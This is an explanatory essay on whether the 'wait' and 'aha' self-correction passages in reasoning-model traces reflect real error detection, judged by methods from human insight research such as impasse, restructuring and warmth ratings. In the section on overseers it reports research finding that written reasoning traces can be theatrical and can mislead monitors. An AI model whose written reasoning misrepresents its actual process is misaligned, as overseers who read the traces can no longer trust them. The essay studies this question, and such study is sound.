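# Are the self-correction moments of reasoning models genuine or stylistic? The evidence judged by the methods of insight research

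## What is a self-correction moment, and what would make it genuine?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent example, o1, in 2024, and the leading AI companies now all sell them. Partway through, a trace often includes a line such as "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here." Such a passage is a self-correction moment, whether or not anything changes after it, and the word that opens it ("wait", "hmm", "actually") is a revision marker.

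A self-correction passage may show that the model detected a problem and returned to an earlier step, as most readers assume. But a model trained on a vast amount of human writing could also produce the same wording without detecting a problem. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the model produces a trace.

### How a reasoning model writes and learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software draws one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. A trace of five thousand tokens therefore takes five thousand runs of the same network, and each later run can use only the tokens already written and the model's processing of them. So the trace is an input to the answer as well as a record of how the model got there.

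Ordinary language models also write intermediate steps if a user asks for them, but reasoning models are trained differently. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version of this training, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In this method, called zero-RL, the developers started from a base model, one that had only learned to continue text, and applied reinforcement learning to it directly, with no example traces to imitate. The model tried maths and coding problems, and each attempt earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. A second reward covered the format of the output.

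The learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), makes the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. An attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ receives the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training then makes the tokens of that attempt more probable if the score is positive, less probable if it is negative. Suppose 4 attempts out of 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nothing in the formula depends on what the trace contains. A "wait" that rescued the solution and a "wait" that did nothing earn the same +1.73, provided both traces ended correctly. Over many thousands of attempts a useful habit should still spread, because the traces that contain it succeed more often. A harmless idle habit can spread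 along with it.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1-Zero and its successor, DeepSeek-R1, includes a trace from an intermediate stage of R1-Zero's training. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, gets a fourth-degree equation, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then proposes to go over the problem again step by step. BGR's *Developers caught DeepSeek R1 having an aha moment on its own* and many other outlets reprinted the "aha moment" quotation.

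DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the model had learned to give a problem more thinking time by re-evaluating its first approach. The training rewarded only answers and format, not re-evaluation, so they took this as evidence that reinforcement learning can bring out sophisticated problem-solving by itself. They added that it was an aha moment for them too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek’s r1*, attributed part of the passage's appeal to the name "aha moment", which fitted both the model and the people watching it.

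Within days, several projects reported the same thing in much smaller models, of 1 to 7 billion parameters, as Liu, Chen and colleagues recount in Sea AI Lab's *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. When they checked base models themselves, most of the self-reflections they counted did not lead to correct answers. *Nature* published a revised version of DeepSeek's report in September 2025. By then, other researchers were trying to apply R1's methods beyond mathematics and coding, according to Gibney's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still reprints the passage.

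The printed excerpt is thin evidence of self-correction. After the exclamation, the model first squares both sides, which is how it had begun, and the excerpt stops before any answer. A reader cannot tell whether there was an error to find, whether the model went on to do anything different, or whether it ended up right. The *Nature* version links the aha moment to a sudden rise in the word "wait" during training, which is a finding about vocabulary.

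DeepSeek-R1, the version most people used, is a harder case because its training included a stage of imitation on traces that the developers had filtered and human annotators had partly corrected. Marjanović and colleagues warn that its human-like patterns may come in large part from that selection. Still, R1 made the subject researchable because anyone could read its traces and download the model to look inside it, whereas OpenAI had kept o1's traces private.

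### Looking inside

While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from these activations, such as which answer the model is going to give.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes of this sort on multiple-choice questions and tracked their predictions through each trace. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe had already given R1's final answer a probability above 90% before the first word of the trace. On a question about the programming language Python, however, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right for Python 2. Midway through the trace, the fact that the question was about Python 3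 came up, and the text and the probe switched to a different answer at around the same point.

In forced answering, the researcher cuts the trace off partway and makes the model answer immediately, to learn what it would have answered at that point. This requires no access to activations. The method is crude in that it gives the model a prompt it would not normally receive.

A probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, such as one that tends to accompany backtracking, and observing whether the model's behaviour changes.

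### Four tests

Using these tools to check whether a self-correction moment changes anything in the model is too weak a test, because every token goes back in as input and shifts the later probabilities a little. Even a stray comma would pass. Extra text can also help without meaning anything. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* cites work at New York University in which strings of dots served in place of a readable chain of thought. This section therefore separates four narrower questions.

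*Signal* concerns whether the moment follows an actual error or real doubt. Doubt here means something measurable, such as a probe reading that wavers between answers. Being stuck, which psychologists call impasse, would also count. Self-correction moments must follow error or doubt more often than other points in the trace do. If a model wrote "wait" after every fifth sentence, some of those would follow errors by chance, but the word would still carry no information.

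*Change* means that the approach after the self-correction differs from the approach before it. A person or a grading model can judge this from the text. Switching from algebra to trial and error counts as change, but it falls short of what psychologists call restructuring, which is seeing the problem itself in a new way.

*Use* means that the later answer depends on the passage. To test this, a researcher deletes the passage or replaces it with neutral text of the same length, then has the model continue from that point many times. If the same answers come out in the same proportions as they do with the passage intact, the answer did not depend on it.

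*Benefit* asks whether the moment makes correct answers more likely. The trap is difficulty: hard problems may draw both more reconsideration and more wrong answers, so traces with a "wait" can look worse even if the "wait" did no harm. The fair comparison holds the problem and the trace up to that point fixed:

benefit = P(correct | same start, with the moment) − P(correct | same start, without it)

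A positive benefit implies use, because a passage can't improve an answer that doesn't depend on it. An answer can, however, depend on the passage without improving. Signal and change can each be present or absent regardless of the other properties.

For example, Marjanović and colleagues print R1's trace for a problem from a primary-school maths benchmark. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. The trace first calculates 1 bolt of white and a total of 3. After "Wait, let me make sure", it repeats the sum and gets 3 again. After "hold on", it gives another reading of the sentence and still gets 3. It then brings up the possibility that "half that much" means half of the total, rules this out on grammatical grounds, and settles on 3.

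In the first of two invented variants, the model wrongly writes that half of 2 is 0.5, which gives 2.5 bolts. It then writes "Wait, half of 2 is 1" and answers 3. In the second, it reaches 3 correctly but then writes "Wait, maybe it means half of the total", and this time accepts the idea. If white is half the total, blue is the other half, so white is also 2 and the answer becomes 4.

| Variant | Signal | Change | Use | Benefit |
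|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck (R1's real trace): 3, "wait", 3 | No error; doubt unknown | No | Probably not | None visible |
| Repaired slip: 2.5, "wait", 3 | Yes | No, same method | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong turn: 3, "wait", 4 | No error | Yes | Yes | No, it does harm |

The wrong turn has the most dramatic change of approach and the worst result. The repaired slip is the most useful of the three but involves no new idea, so a study that counts only changes of approach would miss it. The wording of the recheck can't show whether R1 was in doubt. R1 wrote early in that trace that it was "not super confident with these kinds of problems", but only a measurement from inside the model could show whether any internal state corresponded to that statement.

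Calling the recheck worthless because of one trace would also be unfair. A bookkeeper who adds up a column twice usually gets the same total, but the habit is useful because it catches an error when the totals differ. The benefit of rechecking is an average over many traces, which any single example, including the famous one, can only illustrate.

### Two views, and why overseers care

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI has made one of the strongest claims for taking traces seriously, telling Quanta Magazine that "the whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would." Outsiders cannot check this on OpenAI's own models because the company, like Google DeepMind and Anthropic, does not publish raw traces. Research on R1, an open model, does offer support. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations were about twice as frequent per step in traces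 where the probe was not confident throughout as in those where it was. They read this as a sign that the passages reflect genuine uncertainty, although they found no consistent link between when the passages occur and when the probe's output shifts.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a working hypothesis that a trace fills the model's context with text that makes a good answer more likely, much as mumbling can jog one's memory, and that the meaning of the text hardly matters. When his laboratory replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces and concluded that mid-trace changes of strategy are symptoms of unstable behaviour rather than a mechanism for self-correction.

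These positions conflict less than they seem to, and all of them could be right about the same model, because they address different questions. Boppana's team mostly tested signal. Kambhampati's argument is about use, specifically whether the words have their effect through their meaning. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro define an "Aha!" moment as a switch to a different strategy that improves performance, which combines change with benefit.

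People who oversee AI systems need to know which test a moment passes. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that safety depends increasingly on the ability to audit models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. Reading traces is one of the easiest ways to monitor a model, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the written rationale can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. A monitor who treats "wait, this looks wrong" as evidence of doubt needs signal but not benefit. An engineer who lets a model run unattended because it catches its own mistakes needs benefit, even if the model's expressions of doubt are only stylistic.

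## What do psychologists mean by impasse and restructuring, and how do they detect them?

The idea of restructuring comes from the Gestalt psychologists, who began studying perception in Germany in the early twentieth century. They held that people solve some problems by seeing the situation differently, much as an ambiguous drawing can flip from one figure to another. Wolfgang Köhler's famous example was Sultan, a chimpanzee with two hollow sticks, each too short to reach a banana outside the cage. After failing with one stick at a time, Sultan pushed one into the other and pulled in the fruit.

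Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it, so the solver has to start seeing the box as a shelf rather than a container. Max Wertheimer called this kind of thinking productive, as opposed to reproductive thinking, which applies a method the person already knows.

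The Gestalt psychologists described restructuring better than they explained it. They said that the mental field reorganises itself into a more balanced state, but this doesn't explain why one puzzle takes ten seconds and a similar one takes five minutes. Öllinger, in *Problem solving*, stresses their influence on later research but finds methodological flaws in their approach.

### From a misleading first reading to a new one

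Stellan Ohlsson, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, turned the Gestalt idea into something more testable, now known as representational change theory. It addresses a double puzzle. If a person is able to solve a problem, why do they get stuck? And if they are stuck, how do they ever get out? Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, give this sequence:

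1. The solver reads the problem in the light of past experience. This reading activates some knowledge in memory and leaves other knowledge dormant, which limits the moves the solver will consider.
2. If none of those moves works, the solver runs out of them and reaches an impasse, not knowing what to do next.
3. Continued failure changes the representation of the problem. The theory does not require the solver to do this deliberately.
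4. The new representation activates the dormant knowledge and opens new moves. If the solution is short, the solver now finishes quickly.

Knoblich and colleagues proposed two mechanisms for the third step. Constraint relaxation means dropping an assumption about what counts as a solution. Someone facing a locked door normally looks for a key, but in an emergency they may drop the assumption that the door must stay intact and look for an axe. Chunk decomposition means breaking a familiar pattern into its parts. The Roman numeral VII is a loose chunk because the V and the I's mean something by themselves, while X is a tight chunk because its two slanted strokes mean nothing separately.

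These may not be the only mechanisms. Ohlsson had earlier listed elaboration, which adds missing information, and re-encoding, which replaces an interpretation. *Categories of insight and their correlates* reports that the psychologist Robert Weisberg doubted a single process could account for the restructurings in a sample of insight problems, because they varied so much.

### One matchstick problem, step by step

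In matchstick arithmetic, the solver sees a false equation in Roman numerals made of matchsticks and must make it true by moving exactly one stick. Take this one:

III = III + III

People tend to begin by moving sticks between the numerals, since in school arithmetic only the numbers vary, but no such move works here. The solution is to lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat, which turns the plus into a second equals sign and gives III = III = III.

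Reaching this solution requires constraint relaxation, because the solver has to give up the assumptions that you can't simply change an arithmetic sign and that an equation states a calculation to perform. It also requires chunk decomposition, because the solver has to see the plus sign as a vertical stick and a horizontal one, and the equals sign as two horizontal sticks.

Knoblich and colleagues used this kind of analysis to predict the difficulty of four types of problem. They reasoned that a constraint is harder to relax the more of the representation it restricts. Changing a number (type A) affects one numeral, changing a sign (type B) affects a whole term, and accepting III = III = III (type C) affects the form of the entire equation. Type A should therefore be easier than B, and B easier than C. Type D, which requires breaking up a tight chunk, should be harder than A, but they could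 not predict from the theory how it would compare with B and C.

Twenty students at the University of Hamburg worked through two blocks of problems, with five minutes for each problem.

| Type | Problem | Solution | What the solver must change | Median time, first block | Median time, second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numbers only; loose chunks | 40 s | 33 s |
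| B | I = II + II | I = III − II | A number and a sign | 155 s | 38 s |
| C | III = III + III | III = III = III | A sign and the form of the equation | 300 s | 10 s |
| D | XI = III + III | VI = III + III | A number; a tight chunk, X | 140 s | 42 s |

The order was as predicted. The 300 seconds for type C is the time limit, so at least half the students failed to solve that type. A second experiment with 38 people and new problems gave the same order.

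The better evidence comes from a later experiment in which the false equation already contained two equals signs, so solvers saw that form from the start. This removed the obstacle the theory had proposed for type C problems, which then took a median of 27 seconds, while type D problems still took 106.

In the second block, the differences between types disappeared after one encounter, as they should if a relaxed constraint stays relaxed. But the experimenters told students the solution whenever time ran out, so the drop from 300 seconds to 10 shows that the new way of seeing lasts but doesn't show that the students had reached it by themselves.

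The predicted order of difficulty doesn't always hold either. In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) gave 377 students four puzzles, including one tight-chunk and one loose-chunk matchstick equation. The students solved the tight-chunk equation 48% of the time and the loose-chunk one 33% of the time. Wiley and Miller allowed three minutes and gave no feedback, which may partly explain the result. Two equations are also very few for judging a theory of difficulty.

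### Two other routes to a new idea

MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle published a rival account, progress monitoring theory, in 2001. In this theory, the solver picks whichever move seems to make the most progress and looks for a different kind of move only when no available move makes enough progress. The solver does not have to be misled by existing knowledge to get stuck.

They developed the theory on the nine-dot problem, in which the solver must draw four connected straight lines through all the dots in a three-by-three square. *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution* (Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues, 2022) reports that typically fewer than 5% of people solve it within ten minutes. The Gestalt explanation was that people see a square and will not draw outside it. In 1981, Weisberg and Alba told people to draw outside the square, and this did not help much, which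 weakened the Gestalt explanation.

Progress monitoring gives a different reason. A line counts as good enough if it crosses out at least this many new dots:

criterion = dots remaining / lines remaining

The criterion starts at 9/4, or 2.25, so a line through three dots meets it. That leaves six dots and three lines, so the criterion falls to 2, and a line through two new dots meets it. With four dots and two lines left, the criterion is still 2, and another line through two new dots meets it. The solver then discovers that the last line cannot reach both remaining dots. Because all three moves met the criterion, the solver had no reason to look for a different approach until then.

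By the same arithmetic, a version that allows only three lines should be easier, even though its solution needs stranger lines. The first line again takes three dots, which leaves six dots for two lines and a criterion of 3. No ordinary second line crosses three new dots, so solvers run into trouble after one move instead of three. Ormerod and colleagues found that 24 of 69 people (35%) solved the three-line version, against 9 of 67 (13%) for the four-line version.

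Solvers may learn from failure when to look elsewhere without learning where to look. Ormerod and colleagues concede that both theories have this gap and suggest that solvers compare their failed attempts. For instance, if two failed drawings differ in the length of a line, the solver may notice that length can be varied.

*The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving* (Ormerod and MacGregor, 2020) tested both theories on matchstick problems by varying the size of the numbers. Representational change theory does not predict that size matters. If solvers monitor progress, however, a large gap between the two sides should draw them to the stick that would close it. On problems whose solution has the form III = III = III, 4 of 32 people succeeded with small numbers and 21 of 34 with large ones. When the false equation already had that form, 72% succeeded with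 small numbers and 77% with large ones. So prior knowledge made the problem hard, and the visible gap helped people overcome that difficulty. *Testing two cognitive theories of insight* (Jones, 2003) had already compared the two theories, and Ormerod and MacGregor cite it in support of both.

Weisberg argues that restructuring often needs no special process. According to *The Aha! moment* (2021), his theory holds that insight depends mainly on the same conscious operations as other problem solving, and that unconscious processes matter only if those operations end in an impasse. In Duncker's candle problem, for example, a person might try to tack up the candle, find it too heavy, and conclude that it needs support from below. They then look for something flat and notice the box. They have restructured the problem by reasoning from a failure, without reaching an impasse.

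An observer who insists on a long impasse before every restructuring favors some theories of insight over others. Weisberg's theory does not require one, and in progress monitoring theory the search for new ideas can start after a single disappointing move.

### How to tell that someone is stuck

Fedor, Szathmáry and Öllinger (2015), in *Problem solving stages in the five square problem*, distinguish between a solver's mental processes, behaviour and feelings. Researchers can observe only the behaviour directly. The behavioural signs of an impasse are inactivity and the repetition of moves that have already failed.

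Their puzzle was a cross of five matchstick squares, which the solver had to turn into four equal squares by moving three sticks. A computer program recorded every move for up to 15 minutes, and the team counted how many different positions on the grid each of the 129 participants had tried so far. While the count rose, the person was searching. When it stayed flat, the person was either idle or going back to old positions, which the team treated as an impasse. A new rise after that meant the search had widened. The program also gave 87 of the participants an "I'm stuck" button.

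Most people moved between search and impasse several times instead of following the textbook order of search, impasse, insight and renewed search. They also pressed the button no more often during apparent impasses than at other times. Perhaps people are poor judges of being stuck. But someone may also be working productively in their head while the count stays flat, so the mismatch casts some doubt on the behavioural measure too.

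*Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* (Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that people report fewer impasses than their behaviour indicates. Rates based on self-reports may therefore be too low, including the 32% of word puzzles on which participants signalled an impasse in *Deconstructing Insight* (Sandkühler and Bhattacharya, 2008). Similarly, a reasoning model could have reached an impasse even if it doesn't mention being stuck in its reasoning trace.

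Pauses are another possible sign. In earlier work that Chandolia and colleagues cite, people listing ideas paused 6.5 seconds longer before responses that came with an Aha experience, the feeling that an answer arrived suddenly and is right. In their own experiment with 64 students, pauses grew longer and Aha responses became more likely as the lists went on. Running out of easy examples would also lengthen the pauses, so a pause is weak evidence that the person has come to see the task differently.

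### Catching the change before the answer

In 2001, the originators of representational change theory used an eye tracker to look for restructuring as it happened. Twenty-four students in Chicago attempted an easy matchstick problem and two hard ones, III = III + III and XI = III + III. Within five minutes, 23 solved the easy problem, 9 solved the first hard one and 18 solved the second.

The researchers divided each attempt into three equal periods and measured what share of the students' longer fixation time fell on each of the equation's five elements. An even spread would give each element 20%. In the first period, the students looked mostly at the numbers and little at the signs, as expected if they assumed they could change only the numbers. On III = III + III, the students who eventually solved it looked at the signs more and more, exceeding 20% in the last period, while the others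 stayed below 20%. On XI = III + III, attention to the XI rose sharply in the last period, again only among the students who solved it.

This is stronger evidence than a solution time can provide, because attention moved to the element the theory had predicted. Some of that shift in attention may come from solvers checking a move they had already found, since the last period runs up to the moment of solution. The evidence for impasse was less clear. Fixations were longer on the hard problems, which is consistent with solvers staring without trying anything, but the experiment did not reliably show that fixations lengthened more over time on the hard problems than on the easy one.

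Restructuring can be gradual. *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* (Bilalic, 2019) tracked eye movements on matchstick problems and found that solvers often paid progressively more attention to the crucial elements before they found the solution. Sandkühler and Bhattacharya asked people to rate each of their solutions, and the more restructuring people reported, the less sudden the solution tended to feel (a correlation of −0.39). Looking only for a sudden break could therefore miss the gradual cases.

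### What thinking aloud adds, and what it may disturb

Think-aloud speech is the closest human counterpart to a reasoning trace, because both give an observer a running account of the work. In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, Nasvytis and Fan (2026) recorded 189 adults thinking aloud as they worked on five matchstick problems, with four minutes for each. One group got five problems of the same type, and the other got five of different types. Nasvytis and Fan treated each person's first correct solution as the sign that restructuring had occurred.

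Speech did change on the first successful trial. It filled a larger share of the trial than on earlier, failed trials, by about 6 percentage points in the same-type group and 4 in the other. A classifier given only the content of the utterances distinguished first successes from earlier failures with 64% accuracy in the same-type group and 75% in the other, where chance is 50%.

People also mentioned about two fewer candidate moves on the first trial they solved, which Nasvytis and Fan interpret as a sign that the search had narrowed. But solved trials ended at the solution, while failed trials ran for the full four minutes. People could therefore have mentioned fewer moves because they had less time, even if their search had not narrowed.

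The comparison between the groups is more convincing. After their first success, people in the same-type group solved 83.7% of the remaining problems, compared with 44.0% in the other group. Those who ran out of time did not learn the answer, unlike the Hamburg students, so what carried over came from their own work. The same-type group also named the kind of problem more often as they went on, though such remarks rose only from 0.3% to 2.1% of utterances.

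A first success is still only a rough proxy for restructuring, and Nasvytis and Fan acknowledge that they did not measure Aha experiences on each trial. When Wiley and Miller asked students to write down the first move they thought of, 218 of the 382 correct solutions across the four puzzles (57%) began with the right move. In those cases the students showed no false start to overcome, although Wiley and Miller caution that some may have restructured the problem before they wrote anything down.

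Thinking aloud may also interfere with the process it is supposed to record. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported in 1993 that it impaired performance on insight problems, an effect they called verbal overshadowing. Chandolia and colleagues describe think-aloud studies in which solvers stopped talking before the insight came. If the decisive step happens outside language, having to talk could disrupt it, and the transcript would have a gap at that step. However, Weisberg reports that he and Jessica Fleck did not find the impairment on the candle problem.

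A reasoning model can't keep working in silence, as a person can, because it computes only while it writes. Even so, the way it represents a problem might change without the text showing it, and only measurements of its activations could then reveal the change.

### A checklist for restructuring

An impasse makes restructuring more plausible, but Weisberg's account allows the one without the other, so it is not a requirement. A correct answer isn't one either, since a solver can drop a false assumption and still fail to find the solution. The Aha experience and warmth ratings, in which solvers report how close the solution feels, are separate evidence about what the solver feels. Before calling an event restructuring, an observer should see the following:

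1. An early attempt that reveals how the solver reads the problem, such as a first move or the set of moves under consideration.
2. A reason why that reading excludes the solution. In III = III + III, no transfer of a stick between numerals can work.
3. A later move that the first reading ruled out. Transferring a different stick between numerals is just another try, whereas turning the stick in the plus sign qualifies.
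4. Evidence of the change apart from the final answer and the solver's own announcement, such as attention moving to the plus sign before the solution.
5. Carry-over to a new problem that needs the same change. The solver should manage it sooner than someone who has practised only on other types, which a single lucky move would not explain.

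## What do warmth ratings and the Aha experience show, and how far can they be trusted?

Psychologists study insight by collecting warmth ratings while people work on a problem, or by asking afterwards whether the solution came with an Aha experience. Both methods rely on the solver's own report, much as a reader of a reasoning trace relies on the model's own report of an "aha moment". Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested how well such reports match the solver's actual progress and the correctness of the answer.

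### Metcalfe's warmth ratings

People often solve routine problems by comparing their current position with the goal and choosing moves that shrink the difference. Someone working this way should feel steadily "warmer", as in the children's game. If insight is sudden, warmth should stay low until the person finds the answer.

In 1986, the psychologist Janet Metcalfe had people rate how close they felt to the solution every 10 seconds. On 78% of the problems and anagrams they solved correctly, the rating rose by no more than 1 point on a 10-point scale over the whole attempt. Before wrong answers, it climbed more gradually. But Metcalfe did not include routine problems, so the flat ratings might have been typical of all problem solving.

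Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) added a comparison with noninsight problems in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*. Their first experiment used five insight problems and five multistep problems. In one insight problem, water lilies double in area every 24 hours and cover a lake after 60 days, and the solver has to find the day on which the lake is half covered. The answer is day 59, but many people start by dividing 60 by something. The multistep problems included the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves discs between pegs one at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one.

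Every 15 seconds the experimenter clicked, and the solver marked their warmth with a slash on a fresh 3-centimetre line from "cold" to "hot". Metcalfe and Wiebe thought this less distracting than writing numbers. A second experiment replaced the multistep problems with textbook algebra and allowed four minutes per problem. In the last minute before a correct answer, warmth rose gradually on the algebra problems but only a little on the insight problems.

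The students in the second experiment also ranked the problems beforehand by how likely they were to solve them. Their rankings predicted their success moderately well on algebra problems (a correlation of 0.40) but hardly at all on insight problems (0.08). The whole group's success rate on each problem was a better predictor of a student's results, with correlations of 0.60 for algebra and 0.77 for insight problems. On average, students gave themselves a 59% chance of solving the insight problems and solved 34% of them.

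### How to score a warmth curve

Metcalfe and Wiebe left out the rating given with the answer, since anyone who has the answer is "hot". They calculated two scores from the remaining ratings. Differential warmth is the last rating minus the first. Angular warmth is the angle of the line from the first slash to the last on the answer sheet, so it also depends on how long the rise took. Later researchers get much the same information by dividing differential warmth by the time between the two ratings.

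The invented curves below show ratings from 1 to 7, taken every 15 seconds. The final 7, in brackets, is the rating given with the answer.

| Curve | Ratings | Rise before the answer | Rise per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick algebra | 1, 2, 4, 5, (7) | 4 | 5.3 |
| Slow algebra | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, (7) | 4 | 2.7 |
| Insight | 1, 1, 1, 2, (7) | 1 | 1.3 |

The two algebra curves have the same differential warmth but different angular warmth. Metcalfe and Wiebe could not decide which score was more appropriate, so they reported both.

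They then compared problem types within each person, using a statistic called gamma. Take every possible pair of one insight problem and one routine problem that the person solved. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which warmth rose more on the routine problem, and *D* the number in which it rose more on the insight problem. Then

gamma = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

A gamma of 1 means that warmth always rose more on the routine problem, and 0 means no tendency either way. The average was 0.26 for angular warmth in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, with slightly lower values for differential warmth. A gamma of 0.35 means that warmth rose more on the algebra problem in about 68% of the pairs and more on the insight problem in the rest. The tendency is real but too weak for anyone to reliably tell from a single curve which kind of problem the person was solving.

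The sorting of problems also depended partly on how they felt to solvers. Metcalfe and Wiebe took their insight problems from earlier literature, but they allowed themselves to drop any that participants in previous experiments had described as problems to grind out. They admitted that their criterion was not well defined and proposed classifying a problem as an insight problem for a particular person if that person's warmth ratings stay flat and then jump.

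### Later tests with the same kind of problem throughout

Algebra and lily puzzles differ in many ways besides insight, including difficulty and the number of steps, so later researchers gave people only one kind of problem and asked after each one whether the solution had come with an Aha.

In *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (2018), Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues gave 36 adults word puzzles in German. In an English example, the word that goes with "power", "shoe" and "radish" is "horse". Participants rated their warmth, or how close they felt to the solution, from 0 to 4 about every five seconds for up to 30 seconds. Between the third-to-last rating and the last, warmth rose by 2.59 points on puzzles solved with an Aha and by 1.43 on those solved without one.

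This seems to confirm Metcalfe's result, but Metcalfe and Wiebe treated a *small* rise before the answer as the mark of insight, whereas Kizilirmak and colleagues looked for a *large* rise at the end. The two findings are compatible if participants in the later experiment had the answer, or nearly had it, when they gave their last rating. We cannot tell from ratings five seconds apart whether warmth jumped or climbed quickly. Kizilirmak and colleagues acknowledge that their curves are also too coarse to distinguish a flat line with a jump from a slow rise with a surge. They also had few usable puzzles per person, on average about 11 with an Aha and 4 without.

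*Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016) found no reliable difference in how warmth rose before solutions with and without an Aha. In the study, 51 students in Bergen watched 15-second videos of 32 magic tricks and tried to explain each trick. They could watch each video up to three times and rated their warmth between showings and breaks. On a 100-point scale, warmth rose by an average of 2.9 points before solutions with an Aha and 0.3 before the others, a gap well within chance. This comparison uses only 212 of the 971 solutions, because most attempts ended before there were enough ratings to make a curve.

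Hedne and colleagues suggest another reason for the mismatch with the 1987 results. Metcalfe and Wiebe's participants had to be certain before they answered, so someone with a merely plausible answer would have had to convince themselves of it, and their warmth ratings would have risen in the process. That might also explain why warmth rose before wrong answers in 1986. In Bergen, students could submit an answer they doubted and say so. Kizilirmak and colleagues point to the rarity of the Aha in Bergen, where it accompanied 29% of solutions against 76% in their own experiment, and to differences in the instructions. Hedne and colleagues described an Aha as a solution that appears "out of nowhere", while the German instructions also mentioned conviction, ease and positive feeling.

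Laukkonen and Tangen (2018), in *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, compared warmth ratings with Aha reports solution by solution, using 80 students and 20 verbal insight problems. They counted a "warmth insight" whenever a student's ratings showed no progress before the solution. Students with more warmth insights also reported more Ahas (a correlation of 0.61), partly because anyone who solves more problems has more chances of both. Across individual solutions, the correlation was only 0.08.

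Laukkonen and Tangen call the agreement between warmth ratings and Aha reports low or non-existent, which is slightly too harsh. Students reported an Aha for 75.6% of the solutions with flat warmth and for 50.8% of the rest, so an Aha was more likely when warmth stayed flat. Rising warmth, however, did not show whether a student had an Aha, because about half of those solutions came with one. Laukkonen and Tangen explain that a person may give rising ratings because they feel they are making progress with one idea, and then suddenly see that a different one works.

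Restructuring is distinct from suddenness. In Sandkühler and Bhattacharya's word-puzzle experiment, the two were negatively correlated (−0.39). People reported high suddenness and little or no restructuring for 55.6% of the correct solutions they found without a hint, and high levels of both for 23.3%.

Sandkühler and Bhattacharya offer two explanations for the negative correlation between suddenness and restructuring. The first is that a solver who sees the answer at once calls it sudden and has nothing to restructure. The response times support this, since people rated the quickest solutions as sudden and free of restructuring. The second is that the restructuring took place outside awareness, so the solver felt the result but had nothing to report about the process. After a hint, the correlation shrank to −0.08 and people reported much more restructuring. The hint may have made them more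 aware of restructuring, but they also learned from it that they needed a new reading of the puzzle, so they may have reported only what the hint implied. If the second explanation is right, reports of restructuring are least reliable for the solutions that feel most like insight.

### Does an Aha mean the answer is right?

On puzzles with one correct answer, answers that come with an Aha experience are usually more likely to be correct. Salvi and colleagues reported this in 2016, and others have found the same with anagrams, picture puzzles and magic tricks. In a Bergen study of magic tricks, professional magicians judged 57% of the solutions with an Aha to be correct, against 37% of those without. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the strength of any insight from 0 to 10 after each of 30 word puzzles. With each additional point, the odds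 that the answer was correct nearly doubled.

Ormerod and Ross argue in *Modelling insight as a creative domain* that much of this advantage comes from how experimenters sort the answers. A person who runs out of time has no solution to feel an Aha about, so every failure to answer counts as non-insight. So do guesses, which are mostly wrong. The puzzles also tend to let people check their own answers. Once "horse" comes to mind, it takes a second to test it against all three words, and an answer that fails won't feel like a discovery.

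The objection about unanswered problems does not apply to the Bergen result, because Hedne and colleagues excluded timeouts and "don't know" responses. The objection about guesses is a bigger problem for the word-puzzle result, because McGuinness and colleagues told participants to write their best guess if they did not know the answer. Such guesses would tend to be wrong and come without an Aha. They would therefore strengthen the link between Aha experiences and correct answers, even if the feeling did not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions among the answers people believed in.

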